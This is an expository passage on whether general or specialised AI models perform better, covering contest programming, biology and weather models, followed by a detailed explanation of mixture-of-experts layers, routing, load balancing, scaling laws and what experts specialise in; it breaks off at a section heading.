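Programming contests avoid the dispute over judges, because software grades every answer. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks worth part of the points, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

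For the 2024 contest, OpenAI built a specialist called o1-ioi from o1, its general reasoning model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the two steps. The developers first continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. They then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
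2. It also wrote test inputs, and the system ran every candidate on them.
3. The system grouped candidates that gave identical outputs on every input.
4. It ranked the groups by a learned quality score, with penalties for failed tests. The developers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier contests.
5. It submitted the best candidates from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

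The specialist o1-ioi is o1 with further training, so the two models are the same size, and the specialist won easily. On Codeforces, a contest website that rates its users much as chess federations do, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it further to 2214. Three quarters of the gain therefore came from selecting among the model's answers rather than from the extra training.

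OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached a rating of 2724, higher than the specialist's. The table shows both models' scores on the 2024 IOI problems, where a gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice of submissions | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
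| o3, simple selection | 50 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi passed the gold threshold, so its candidates often included correct programs that the hand-built procedure failed to pick. o3 did some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the outputs of the two. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning, without being designed by the developers. The developers still had o3 write about 1,000 solutions per problem, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

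This second result compares the best models available within one company. o3 was newer than o1-ioi and was trained with much more computing power, so its win shows that general progress can quickly overtake a specialist. A version of o3 with its own contest training and selection procedure might have scored even higher, so the result doesn't show that contest-specific work had stopped being useful.

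Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) later tested contest-specific training on two more recent general models, both MoEs, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active. The team fine-tuned both on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model, and gave Nano some reinforcement learning as well. The results below are for single attempts on the 2025 IOI, the 2025 ICPC world finals (a university contest) and a benchmark of contest problems.

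| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano, contest-trained | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra, contest-trained | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

At equal size, the specialist beat the generalist every time. Contest training more than doubled Nano's IOI score, from 130 points to 291, slightly above the general version of Ultra, a model 18 times its size. Ultra gained much less, but it started from a higher level and received less training, so its smaller gain doesn't prove that strong models have little to learn from specialisation. When Ficek and colleagues replaced DeepSeek's solutions with ones from GLM-5.2, Ultra reached 59.4% on the IOI problems, still below GLM-5.2 itself. When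 the best available models were compared on single attempts, generalists came first on the IOI problems, on LiveCodeBench Pro and on the ICPC problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro led with 69.6%.

A contest-specific procedure called GenCorrect raised scores further. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The model then receives the points earned on each subtask and tries again. Five such rounds use up the 50 submissions allowed. With GenCorrect, contest-trained Nano scored 468 points on the 2025 problems, above the gold threshold of 438.3, and contest-trained Ultra scored 502.

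The team ran a further adapted version of Ultra during the 2026 contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, the organisers did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 high-end GPUs. The same contest-trained model averaged 521.7 in five runs with the standard submission procedure, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the last changes to that procedure may have made little difference. The GenCorrect results cover only NVIDIA's own models, and GLM-5.2, which does better on single attempts, might do better with GenCorrect too.

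### Biological sequences and laboratory evidence

In medicine and programming, the models differed in training data as well as breadth. A comparison in biology removes part of the difference in data. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents an MoE model with a trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active, trained on general text and images and more than 100 kinds of scientific task. The report compares it with Biology-Instruction, a smaller language model for questions about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. *Biology-Instructions* (2024) introduced that model and its training data. Both models were trained on this biological data, although the Shanghai team first rewrote it in more fluent language.

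The generalist did better on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5 points, against 39.2 for the specialist. The largest gap was in predicting how brightly a protein glows, where the generalist scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The specialist's score means it had learned almost nothing about the task, so the gap is weak evidence of what a well-built specialist could do. This task and one other, predicting which chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up, account for almost half of the difference in the averages. The generalist's median gain was about 7 points. The specialist did much better at classifying RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, scoring 63.1 against 34.5.

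This is closest to a comparison of the best available models, though the specialist dates from 2024 and may not be the strongest of its kind. The models were not matched for size or budget. The Shanghai team concludes that general and specialised abilities reinforce each other, but the generalist was larger as well as broader, and its data was better worded, so any of these differences could have produced the gain. The team also reports conflicts between scientific and general data during training. To reduce them, it put a different instruction before each type of data, much as π0.7's developers labelled good and bad recordings.

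Broad training alone was not enough to match the specialist on the same biology benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, Kimi K2.5 10.7 and GPT-5.2 10.2, all far below the specialist's average of 39.2. These models were presumably larger than the specialist and trained on much more text, but they had not been trained for these tasks. They also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores.

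General-purpose models did better, by contrast, on a benchmark of laboratory evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions that require a model to interpret images such as spectra, microscope pictures and gels. On average, 24 general-purpose models answered 37.3% correctly, while four science-specialised models answered 25.0%. The best generalist, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%. This is again a best-available comparison, and Han and colleagues say that it does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of scale or training.

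All four specialists come from the same family. One of them is Intern-S1-Pro, which represents generalists in the Shanghai report. It was trained broadly, with an emphasis on science, so it is a generalist compared with a model that only handles biological sequences but a specialist compared with Gemini.

The type of task explains much of the variation in Intern-S1-Pro's results. In the Shanghai report's own tests, it scored four times as high as Gemini 3 Pro on biological sequences but lower on microscope images (63.3 against 69.0). Few general models have had much training on long strings of DNA letters, while reading a graph or judging what a picture supports uses skills that are also needed outside science.

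### Where specialists still lead

Models built for one job remain well ahead of general-purpose language models in a few fields, including chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting.

The chess program Stockfish combines a small neural network, which judges positions, with a search through millions of positions per second. General-purpose language models can explain an opening and play a reasonable game, but they do not play at Stockfish's level unless they run a chess engine. One reason is that a computer can generate an unlimited number of chess games and score each one exactly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess from 44 million games against itself. According to the multitask bound, a task with that much data gains little from sharing with other tasks. Everyday language also contains hardly anything that helps a player calculate twelve moves ahead.

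Weather models also have plenty of data, because forecasting centres combine old observations with physical simulations to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere hour by hour over many decades. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of these reconstructions and has only about 37 million parameters. It predicted most of the variables in its tests more accurately than the leading physical forecasting system of the time, and made a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

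The format of the input matters at least as much here. GraphCast divides the globe into about a million grid points with 227 values at each, so one snapshot of the atmosphere contains roughly 236 million numbers. Writing one out as text would take hundreds of prompts of a million tokens each. A general-purpose model would need a separate input system for such data. Intern-S1-Pro has one for measurements that change over time, and its paper compares the model with general models that received the same data as text or pictures. On one task with animal sounds or similar biological signals, Intern-S1-Pro scored 88.3 and the others scored between 5.8 and 17.9. The other models were mostly small or older, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the input system.

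The data explanation fits protein structure prediction less well. When DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, researchers had determined only about 170,000 protein structures by experiment, a small number for training a neural network. The developers compensated with a design specific to the problem. The network compares a protein with related sequences from other species, because parts of a protein that change together over evolution often touch each other, and it represents positions in three-dimensional space directly. General-purpose models have not made such systems unnecessary. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) instead describes language models that coordinate specialised biological models and interpret their results.

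In all three fields the task is fixed, and a developer can score a prediction against a game's outcome, a measured structure or the next day's weather. These conditions help developers build a good specialist, but generalists can also do well under them. General models do very well in programming contests, for example, which also have fixed rules, exact scoring and plenty of past problems. Programs differ in being text, and they appear throughout a general-purpose model's pretraining data. Practice at programming is also useful for many other tasks, so developers have good reason to invest in it. They have much less reason to use model capacity on global grids of air pressure.

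Even these specialists can benefit from training on a broad range of data within their field. Microsoft's Aurora is a single model pretrained on many kinds of weather and climate data, which its developers then fine-tuned to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms. These tasks can reuse one learned representation because they share physics, much as language tasks can because they share a language.

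### Separating breadth from scale

When the best available generalist beats the best available specialist, it is usually also larger, newer and better funded. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, most medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this partly to developers having built the medical models from outdated ones. Together with the Llama 2 results, this suggests that medical training often improves a model, but by less than the gain from one generation of general models to the next.

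Most comparisons set a large, broad model against a small, narrow one. If $S$ is the score on the specialist's task, the difference they measure has two parts:

$$S_{\text{large, broad}} - S_{\text{small, narrow}} = \left(S_{\text{large, broad}} - S_{\text{large, narrow}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{large, narrow}} - S_{\text{small, narrow}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of breadth in a large model, and the second is the effect of size. Calculating either requires a score from a large, narrow model, which developers seldom build. The invented scores below show how much both effects can depend on that model's score.

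| Model | Scores if breadth helps | Scores if breadth hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Small, narrow | 70 | 70 |
| Large, narrow | 74 | 88 |
| Large, broad | 84 | 84 |

The generalist beats the small specialist by 14 points in both cases, but breadth raises its score by 10 points in the first and lowers it by 4 in the second.

An experiment to measure the effect of breadth could use programming, which has plenty of training text and new contest problems every year. At each of several sizes, researchers would train three models from scratch:

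- a narrow model, on 100 billion tokens of programs and programming problems;
- a broad model, on the same 100 billion tokens mixed with 400 billion tokens of other text;
- a longer-trained narrow model, which goes through the 100 billion programming tokens five times.

The broad model and the first narrow one have the same size and programming data, so the difference between them is transfer as defined earlier. But the broad model also receives five times as much training computation, which the longer-trained narrow model controls for. If the broad model beats that model too, it has learned something from the other text that more training on the same programs could not provide. Repeating data brings diminishing returns, so a fourth model trained on 500 billion distinct programming tokens would show whether broad text merely substitutes for scarce programming data.

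The researchers would have to remove programs from the other text so that the broad model doesn't get more programming data. They would also need to tune every model with equal care, train each more than once to measure the effect of chance, and test them all on problems written after the training data was collected. Every model should get the same number of attempts and the same selection procedure, since the o1-ioi and NVIDIA results show that attempts and selection can matter more than training.

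The largest model in such a series would not have to be very expensive to train. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.4 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 13,000 hours, or roughly $27,000 at $2 an hour.

Testing a range of sizes is essential because the effect of breadth may change with size. A small broad model might do worse than its narrow counterpart for lack of capacity, as the hypothetical hospital's small generalist did, while a larger one does better. Researchers could fit a curve to the gap across sizes, as *ATLAS* did for languages, and estimate where it crosses zero. Extending that curve to models with a trillion parameters would still be a guess, but only about the effect of breadth.

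## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A broad model may need more capacity than a narrow one, and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer can add that capacity with little extra computation per token. The idea began as a remedy for interference.

### Several small networks and a gate

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) observed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* that a single network trained on different subtasks tends to learn slowly and generalise poorly. They replaced it with several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that assigns each expert a probability for each input. When an answer is wrong, training mainly changes the experts responsible for that input. In the earlier example, where two tasks pull one parameter towards 1 and −1, two experts could each hold one of the values.

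The gate and the experts learn together, so nobody has to decide in advance which inputs belong to which expert. But the experts need a reason to divide the work. Suppose the right answer is 1, and two experts with equal probabilities answer 0 and 2. If training scores the average of their answers, the error is zero and neither expert improves. Jacobs and colleagues therefore proposed scoring each expert's answer separately:

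$$E = \sum_i p_i\,(d - o_i)^2$$

Here $d$ is the right answer, $o_i$ is expert $i$'s answer and $p_i$ is its probability. The error in the example is now 1, and both experts' answers have to move towards the right answer. Training also raises the probability of any expert whose error is below the weighted average, so an expert that is slightly better on one kind of input can come to specialise in it. The experiments used a variant of this formula in which the best-fitting expert learns fastest.

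The test was to tell four vowels apart from two measured frequencies of the speaker's voice. Mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a set error, while single networks with roughly as many parameters needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them were 90% accurate on new speakers, so on this task the experts shortened training but didn't improve accuracy. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) found that a mixture was more accurate than a single network on a harder test with ten vowels. Given the same two frequencies, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers and the single network 23.3%.

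In both studies, many experts ended up with a probability near zero for every input. This did no harm in models with a few thousand parameters, and Nowlan and Hinton thought it partly explained why the mixtures generalised well, but it became a serious problem in large models.

### Running only a few experts

In the 1991 design, the mixture was the whole model, and the gate made one decision for the whole input. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed an MoE layer between two other layers of a language model, where the gate made a new choice at every position in the text. Earlier researchers had already built mixtures into deeper networks. The 2017 paper's main advance was to make the choice sparse, so that the model ran only the experts with the highest scores.

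In one experiment, Shazeer and colleagues raised the number of stored experts from 4 to 4,096 while still running four experts and about 8 million multiply-and-add operations for each word. The largest model had a perplexity 24% lower than models with the same computation and no spare experts. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 30 is equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely words. The team also trained MoE layers with up to 137 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3 three years later.

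### One token's path through a modern layer

Most MoE language models today are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network in most or all blocks with a set of feed-forward networks called experts.

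Let $x$ be the token's vector when it reaches the experts. The router multiplies $x$ by a table of learned numbers, $W$, with one row for each of the $N$ experts. This gives each expert a score:

$$z = Wx$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer then selects the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Calling this set $T$, the output is

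$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_{j} S_j(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of routed expert $i$. The $S_j$ are shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. The block adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result to the next block.

With four routed experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the calculation is as follows.

| Expert | Score $z_i$ | $e^{z_i}$ | Probability | Weight if rescaled |
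|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | does not run |
| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | does not run |

Suppose that for one number in the output vector, expert 1 gives 10, expert 2 gives −4 and a shared expert gives 3. The layer's output is then $0.644 \times 10 - 0.237 \times 4 + 3$, or about 8.5. The two weights add up to only 0.881, so some designs rescale them to add up to 1, which changes the output to about 9.2. Shazeer and colleagues rescaled the weights, while *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses the original probabilities. The choice seems to matter little. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) found no obvious difference in loss.

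Rescaling fails when $k = 1$ because the one remaining weight is always 1, whatever the score. Training improves the router through these weights. If giving expert 1 more weight would have improved the prediction, gradient descent raises its score for similar tokens. When the weight is fixed at 1, changing the score slightly doesn't change the prediction, so the router gets no gradient from the prediction error.

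A modern layer adds up its experts' outputs. Jacobs and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of blending because it tends to involve many experts in every answer. Modern layers prevent that directly by limiting the number of experts used to $k$.

Shared experts can learn what is useful for every token, so the routed experts do not each have to learn it. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts did significantly better than those without, but a few shared experts seem to be enough. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, recommend just one for large training runs.

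### Keeping every expert in use

Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, a failure called router collapse. Shazeer and colleagues describe this imbalance as self-reinforcing, because an expert with a small early lead receives more tokens, learns more from them and is then sent even more. The neglected experts take up memory without contributing anything.

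The usual remedy adds a load-balancing term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the assignments in a batch of tokens, $P_i$ is its average probability over the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When four experts are used equally, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the balancing term is 1. If every token had the scores in the table, experts 1 and 2 would each receive half the assignments, and the term would be $4 \times (0.5 \times 0.644 + 0.5 \times 0.237)$, or 1.76. Training reduces the term by shifting probability from overused experts to underused ones.

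Balancing the load across experts can conflict with specialisation. If a batch is mostly program code, the best experts for code should receive most of the tokens, but the balancing term pushes some of them to other experts. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the risk of collapse but sends more tokens to less suitable experts.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace part of this conflict to individual training steps. When the router sends a token to an expert, the prediction loss adjusts both the expert's row in $W$ and the expert's input weights along the direction of $x$. Over time, the row comes to summarise the tokens that trained the expert. To test this, they replaced the learned rows with running averages of the tokens sent to each expert, and the model's perplexity rose only modestly. The balancing term, by contrast, adjusts every row for every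 token, including the rows of experts that never processed it.

An alternative is to leave the loss alone and add a bias $b_i$ to each score when choosing the top $k$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

Each update raises the bias of an underused expert by a small amount $\gamma$ and lowers that of an overused one. In the version Ahrac and colleagues tested, the bias affects which experts run but not their weights in the sum. They trained two billion-parameter models, one with the balancing term and one with the bias rule. The average cosine similarity between router rows, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing term and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias rule.

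Ahrac and colleagues interpret the similar rows as a loss of specialisation, but the similarity alone does not establish this. A component shared by all rows adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The earlier studies they cite, in which the balancing term harmed specialisation or language modelling, are more direct evidence.

The conflict also depends on how much text is used to calculate the balance. Wang, Bhagia and Min point out that many training systems calculate it over only a few documents, which pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts. With a larger and more varied set, an expert can process many tokens from one document and few or none from the next, and total use can still be even across experts.

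### More parameters for the same computation

An MoE model's two parameter counts follow from its design. If $N_0$ is the number of parameters outside the routed experts and $N_e$ is the size of one expert, added up over all layers, then

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_0 + N\,N_e, \qquad N_{\text{active}} = N_0 + k\,N_e$$

Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but leaves the number used for each token almost unchanged. With $N_0 = 2$ billion shared parameters, $N_e = 1$ billion parameters per expert and $k = 4$ experts per token, a model with 100 experts stores 102 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token. Doubling the number of experts raises the total to 202 billion, while the number used for each token stays at 6 billion, apart from a slightly larger router.

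Recent large models use this freedom to very different degrees.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | 1 trillion | 22 billion | 2% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |

Researchers can measure how much the extra parameters help by training a dense model and an MoE on the same text with the same number of active parameters. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this with 130 billion tokens and 1 billion active parameters. Their MoE had 14 billion parameters in total, with 128 experts per layer.

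| Test | Dense | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The MoE scored higher on every test. Guessing earns about 25 on MMLU, which has four options per question, so the MoE's 37.5 is 12.5 points above chance, while the other model's 33.0 is 8 points above. The two models used the same computation per token, but the MoE stored about 14 times as many parameters and so needed far more memory. The result does not show how much of the gain comes from less interference, because extra capacity can also help a model trained on one subject.

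Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, giving an MoE and a dense model the same total number of parameters, the same training computation and the same text. An MoE uses less computation per token, so it can process more tokens in total. At the best setting they found, with about 20% of the parameters active, it processes roughly five times as many. Because the amount of distinct text was fixed, the MoE trained on it several times. It still did better than the dense model at both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so an MoE's advantage does not always depend on having more total parameters.

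### Scaling laws for MoE models

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to estimate how much computation MoE layers save. They define efficiency leverage as the training computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation an MoE needs to reach it. At a fixed computation per token, the loss fell steadily as the active share of the experts shrank from 100% to 0.8%, the lowest value they tried. The leverage also grew with the amount of training computation.

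They tested the resulting formula on a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. An MoE with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion. The MoE used less than a seventh of the computation but stored almost three times as many parameters.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, include the memory limit in the calculation. They fit one formula to dense and MoE models with different numbers of experts, $E$:

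$$\mathcal{L} = m(E)\,N_{\text{active}}^{\mu(E)} + n(E)\,D^{\nu(E)} + c$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term falls as the model uses more parameters per token, and the second falls as it trains on more text. The number of experts changes how large these two terms are and how fast they fall. The last term, $c$, is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no design can remove. The table gives the formula's predicted best number of experts for a given memory and training budget. A value of 1 means a dense model. Each of these MoEs sends a token to one expert per layer.

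| Training budget (operations) | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| $10^{22}$ | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| $10^{23}$ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| $10^{24}$ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When memory is scarce and computation is plentiful, it is best to use every parameter that fits in memory on every token, as a dense model does. A developer who wants a strong model for a single consumer graphics card may therefore prefer a dense one. The lower rows are uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 5 billion parameters.

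Researchers have disagreed about whether the advantage lasts as models grow. According to Ludziejewski and colleagues, a 2022 study by Clark and others concluded that MoEs are more efficient only up to a certain size. But that study kept the amount of training text fixed. Both later studies let the text grow with the budget and found that the savings increased.

Training loss can also exaggerate an MoE's advantage on some tasks. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared models that had reached the same loss. The models did equally well on questions about language, common sense and world knowledge, however small the share of their parameters that was active. On reading comprehension, models with fewer active parameters did worse. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such questions need more computation per token than a very sparse model provides. In support of this,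 writing out intermediate steps helped MoEs more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. They warn that their experiments were limited in scale.

### Memory and communication

The next token may use different experts, so the hardware normally has to keep all of them in fast memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, which requires at least nine GPUs with 80 GB each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token, would fit on one.

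Experts also make it harder to keep a processor busy. Reading parameters from memory takes time, so servers process tokens from many users together and use each parameter several times once they have read it. In a dense layer, all $b$ tokens in a batch use the same parameters. In an MoE layer, each expert receives on average only

$$\frac{kb}{N}$$

tokens. With 128 routed experts, $k = 8$ and a batch of 32 tokens, that is two tokens per expert. If the choices were random, about 87% of the experts would receive at least one token, so the processor would have to read most of the layer but would get little use out of each part. To give every expert 32 tokens, the server would need a batch of 512.

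Large models spread their experts over many chips. At each MoE layer, the system has to send a token's vector to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it and then bring the results back. Shazeer and colleagues calculated that the work an expert does for each number it receives or returns is proportional to the width of its hidden layer. Chips running narrow experts therefore spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. But fairly narrow experts give the lowest loss. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the best width was about a sixth of the length of the token's vector. Uneven use of the experts adds another delay, because the other chips have to wait for the one with the most heavily used expert.

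In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) include these delays when choosing a model. When they counted only arithmetic, predicted loss kept falling as designs became sparser, up to the sparsest they considered, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. They then fixed the hardware at four servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, running for five days. Beyond about 96% inactive, the servers could no longer complete the planned computation in time. The best design under this limit was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one. In training runs with up to 250 billion parameters, the designs also ranked differently when the team counted hardware time instead of arithmetic, as their method had predicted. The best share of parameters to keep active therefore depends partly on the speed of a developer's network.

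### What every token still shares

An MoE model splits only its feed-forward networks into experts. Text on any subject passes through the same embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), attention layers and shared experts. Many models also keep the first few blocks dense. In Tian and colleagues' tests, making up to three of 60 layers dense had little effect on the loss and made routing more even.

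In the notation of multitask theory, these common parts belong to the representation $h$, which learns from all $nT$ examples. A routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives, which is about one in 16 with 128 experts and $k = 8$ if tokens are spread evenly. The experts therefore lose some of the benefit of pooled data but are partly protected from interference, while the rest of the network keeps the full benefit.

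The experts are also much less isolated than separate models. The router selects experts separately for each token in each MoE layer, so one sentence can pass through dozens of experts, and text on many other subjects may use the same ones. All experts in a layer receive vectors from the same attention layer and add their outputs to the same stream of vectors between blocks. If training on legal text improves how attention links a pronoun to its noun, every expert in the later layers receives better input, including those that mostly process poetry. Improvements cannot spread this way between separate specialist models. Sharing can also cause interference, because poetry and tax law still compete for the same attention parameters, and adding experts does not increase their number.

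## What the experts in a mixture specialise in

If each expert in an MoE model specialised in a subject such as law or biology, as the name "expert" suggests, the model would be close to a collection of subject specialists that share some layers. Its success would then count partly as a success for specialists.

The simplest way to find out what each expert specialises in is to count how often the router picks it for text on each subject. Researchers can also remove experts and see which abilities get worse, or look for the features of a text that make the router pick a particular expert.

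Counts are easy to misread. Suppose an expert receives 1% of all the assignments in its layer but 4% of those from legal text, and legal text makes up 2% of the total. The share of legal text in the expert's own work is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.02}{0.01} = 0.08$$

Legal tokens make up only 8% of what this expert processes, but it looks like a law expert because the router picks it four times as often for legal tokens as for tokens in general. Several apparent contradictions in this field come from confusing the share of an expert's tokens that belong to a subject with how much more often the router picks the expert for that subject.

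### The same experts for every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (ACL 2026) examined routing in three models on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. It found that a small group of experts, which it calls a "standing committee", received more than half of the routing weight whatever the subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes two other studies with similar results. In all of this work, some experts outside the central group did respond to the subject.

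Wang and colleagues point out that these studies used short inputs, with fewer than 100 tokens for an MMLU question. The questions also share a layout, so the committee may partly be responding to the exam format. Load balancing makes this more plausible, because a group that dominates on exam questions is probably used less on other text.

Experts don't divide ordinary text much by subject either. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied two small MoE models on the Pile, a text collection with separate parts for medical papers, code, court opinions and so on. The experts received text from each part roughly in proportion to its size.

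### Why similar tokens get the same experts

Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation comes from how a model represents text, not from the routing design. They start from the router's formula, $z = Wx$, where $x$ is the token's vector and $z$ is the list of expert scores.

1. Because the router only multiplies, the scores of two tokens differ by $W(x - x')$.
2. If the two vectors are nearly equal, the scores are too, and the router will usually pick the same experts. Near a tie, a tiny difference can still change the choice.
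3. Real token vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the main directions of variation. Then

$$\lVert W(x - x')\rVert \le \lVert W\Pi\rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x')\rVert + \text{remainder}$$

   and the remainder is small if those directions capture most of the variation. Two tokens therefore only need to be close in the main directions.
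4. Texts on one subject tend to have similar vectors, so they tend to use the same experts. The division by subject was already there in the vectors when they reached the router.

Tokens with very different vectors can also get the same experts. Suppose a router uses only the first two numbers of a three-number vector. If "court" is (2, 1, 5) and "enzyme" is (2, 1, −5), both words get the same scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has vectors of 2,048 numbers and 256 experts per layer, so a vector can change in at least 1,792 independent directions without affecting the scores. The experts still receive the whole vector, so a single expert can process "court" and "enzyme" quite differently.

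In measurements on five models, tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but tokens with different vectors sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls similarity of vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but these measurements support only "sufficient".

The argument also leaves open whether the vectors are organised by subject. If legal text occupied its own region, a linear router could easily give it its own experts. Wang and colleagues compared web pages with mathematical texts and found that pairs from different collections had less similar vectors than pairs from the same collection, and that pairs with less similar vectors used less similar experts. The argument doesn't establish what causes what during training either, because the router, the experts and the vectors all change together, and the experts in early layers help produce the vectors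 that later routers receive. To show that the routing design has no influence, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different routers and compare the results.

At a finer level, expert use was hard to relate to meaning. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics contest, and ran them through three MoE models. Two solutions shared about 60% of their most-used experts, whether they came from different language models solving the same problem or from the same language model solving different problems. The way a solution was written therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. All the texts were mathematical, though, so the study gives little evidence about how routing differs between subjects.

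Which experts a model uses can also depend on whether it is reading or writing. In its late layers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon while reading them, but the experts diverged once it began to answer the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included answers. Another model, not trained to reason at length, showed no comparable effect. Studies that record expert use only on exam questions could therefore miss specialisation that appears in the answers.

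### Many narrow features in one expert

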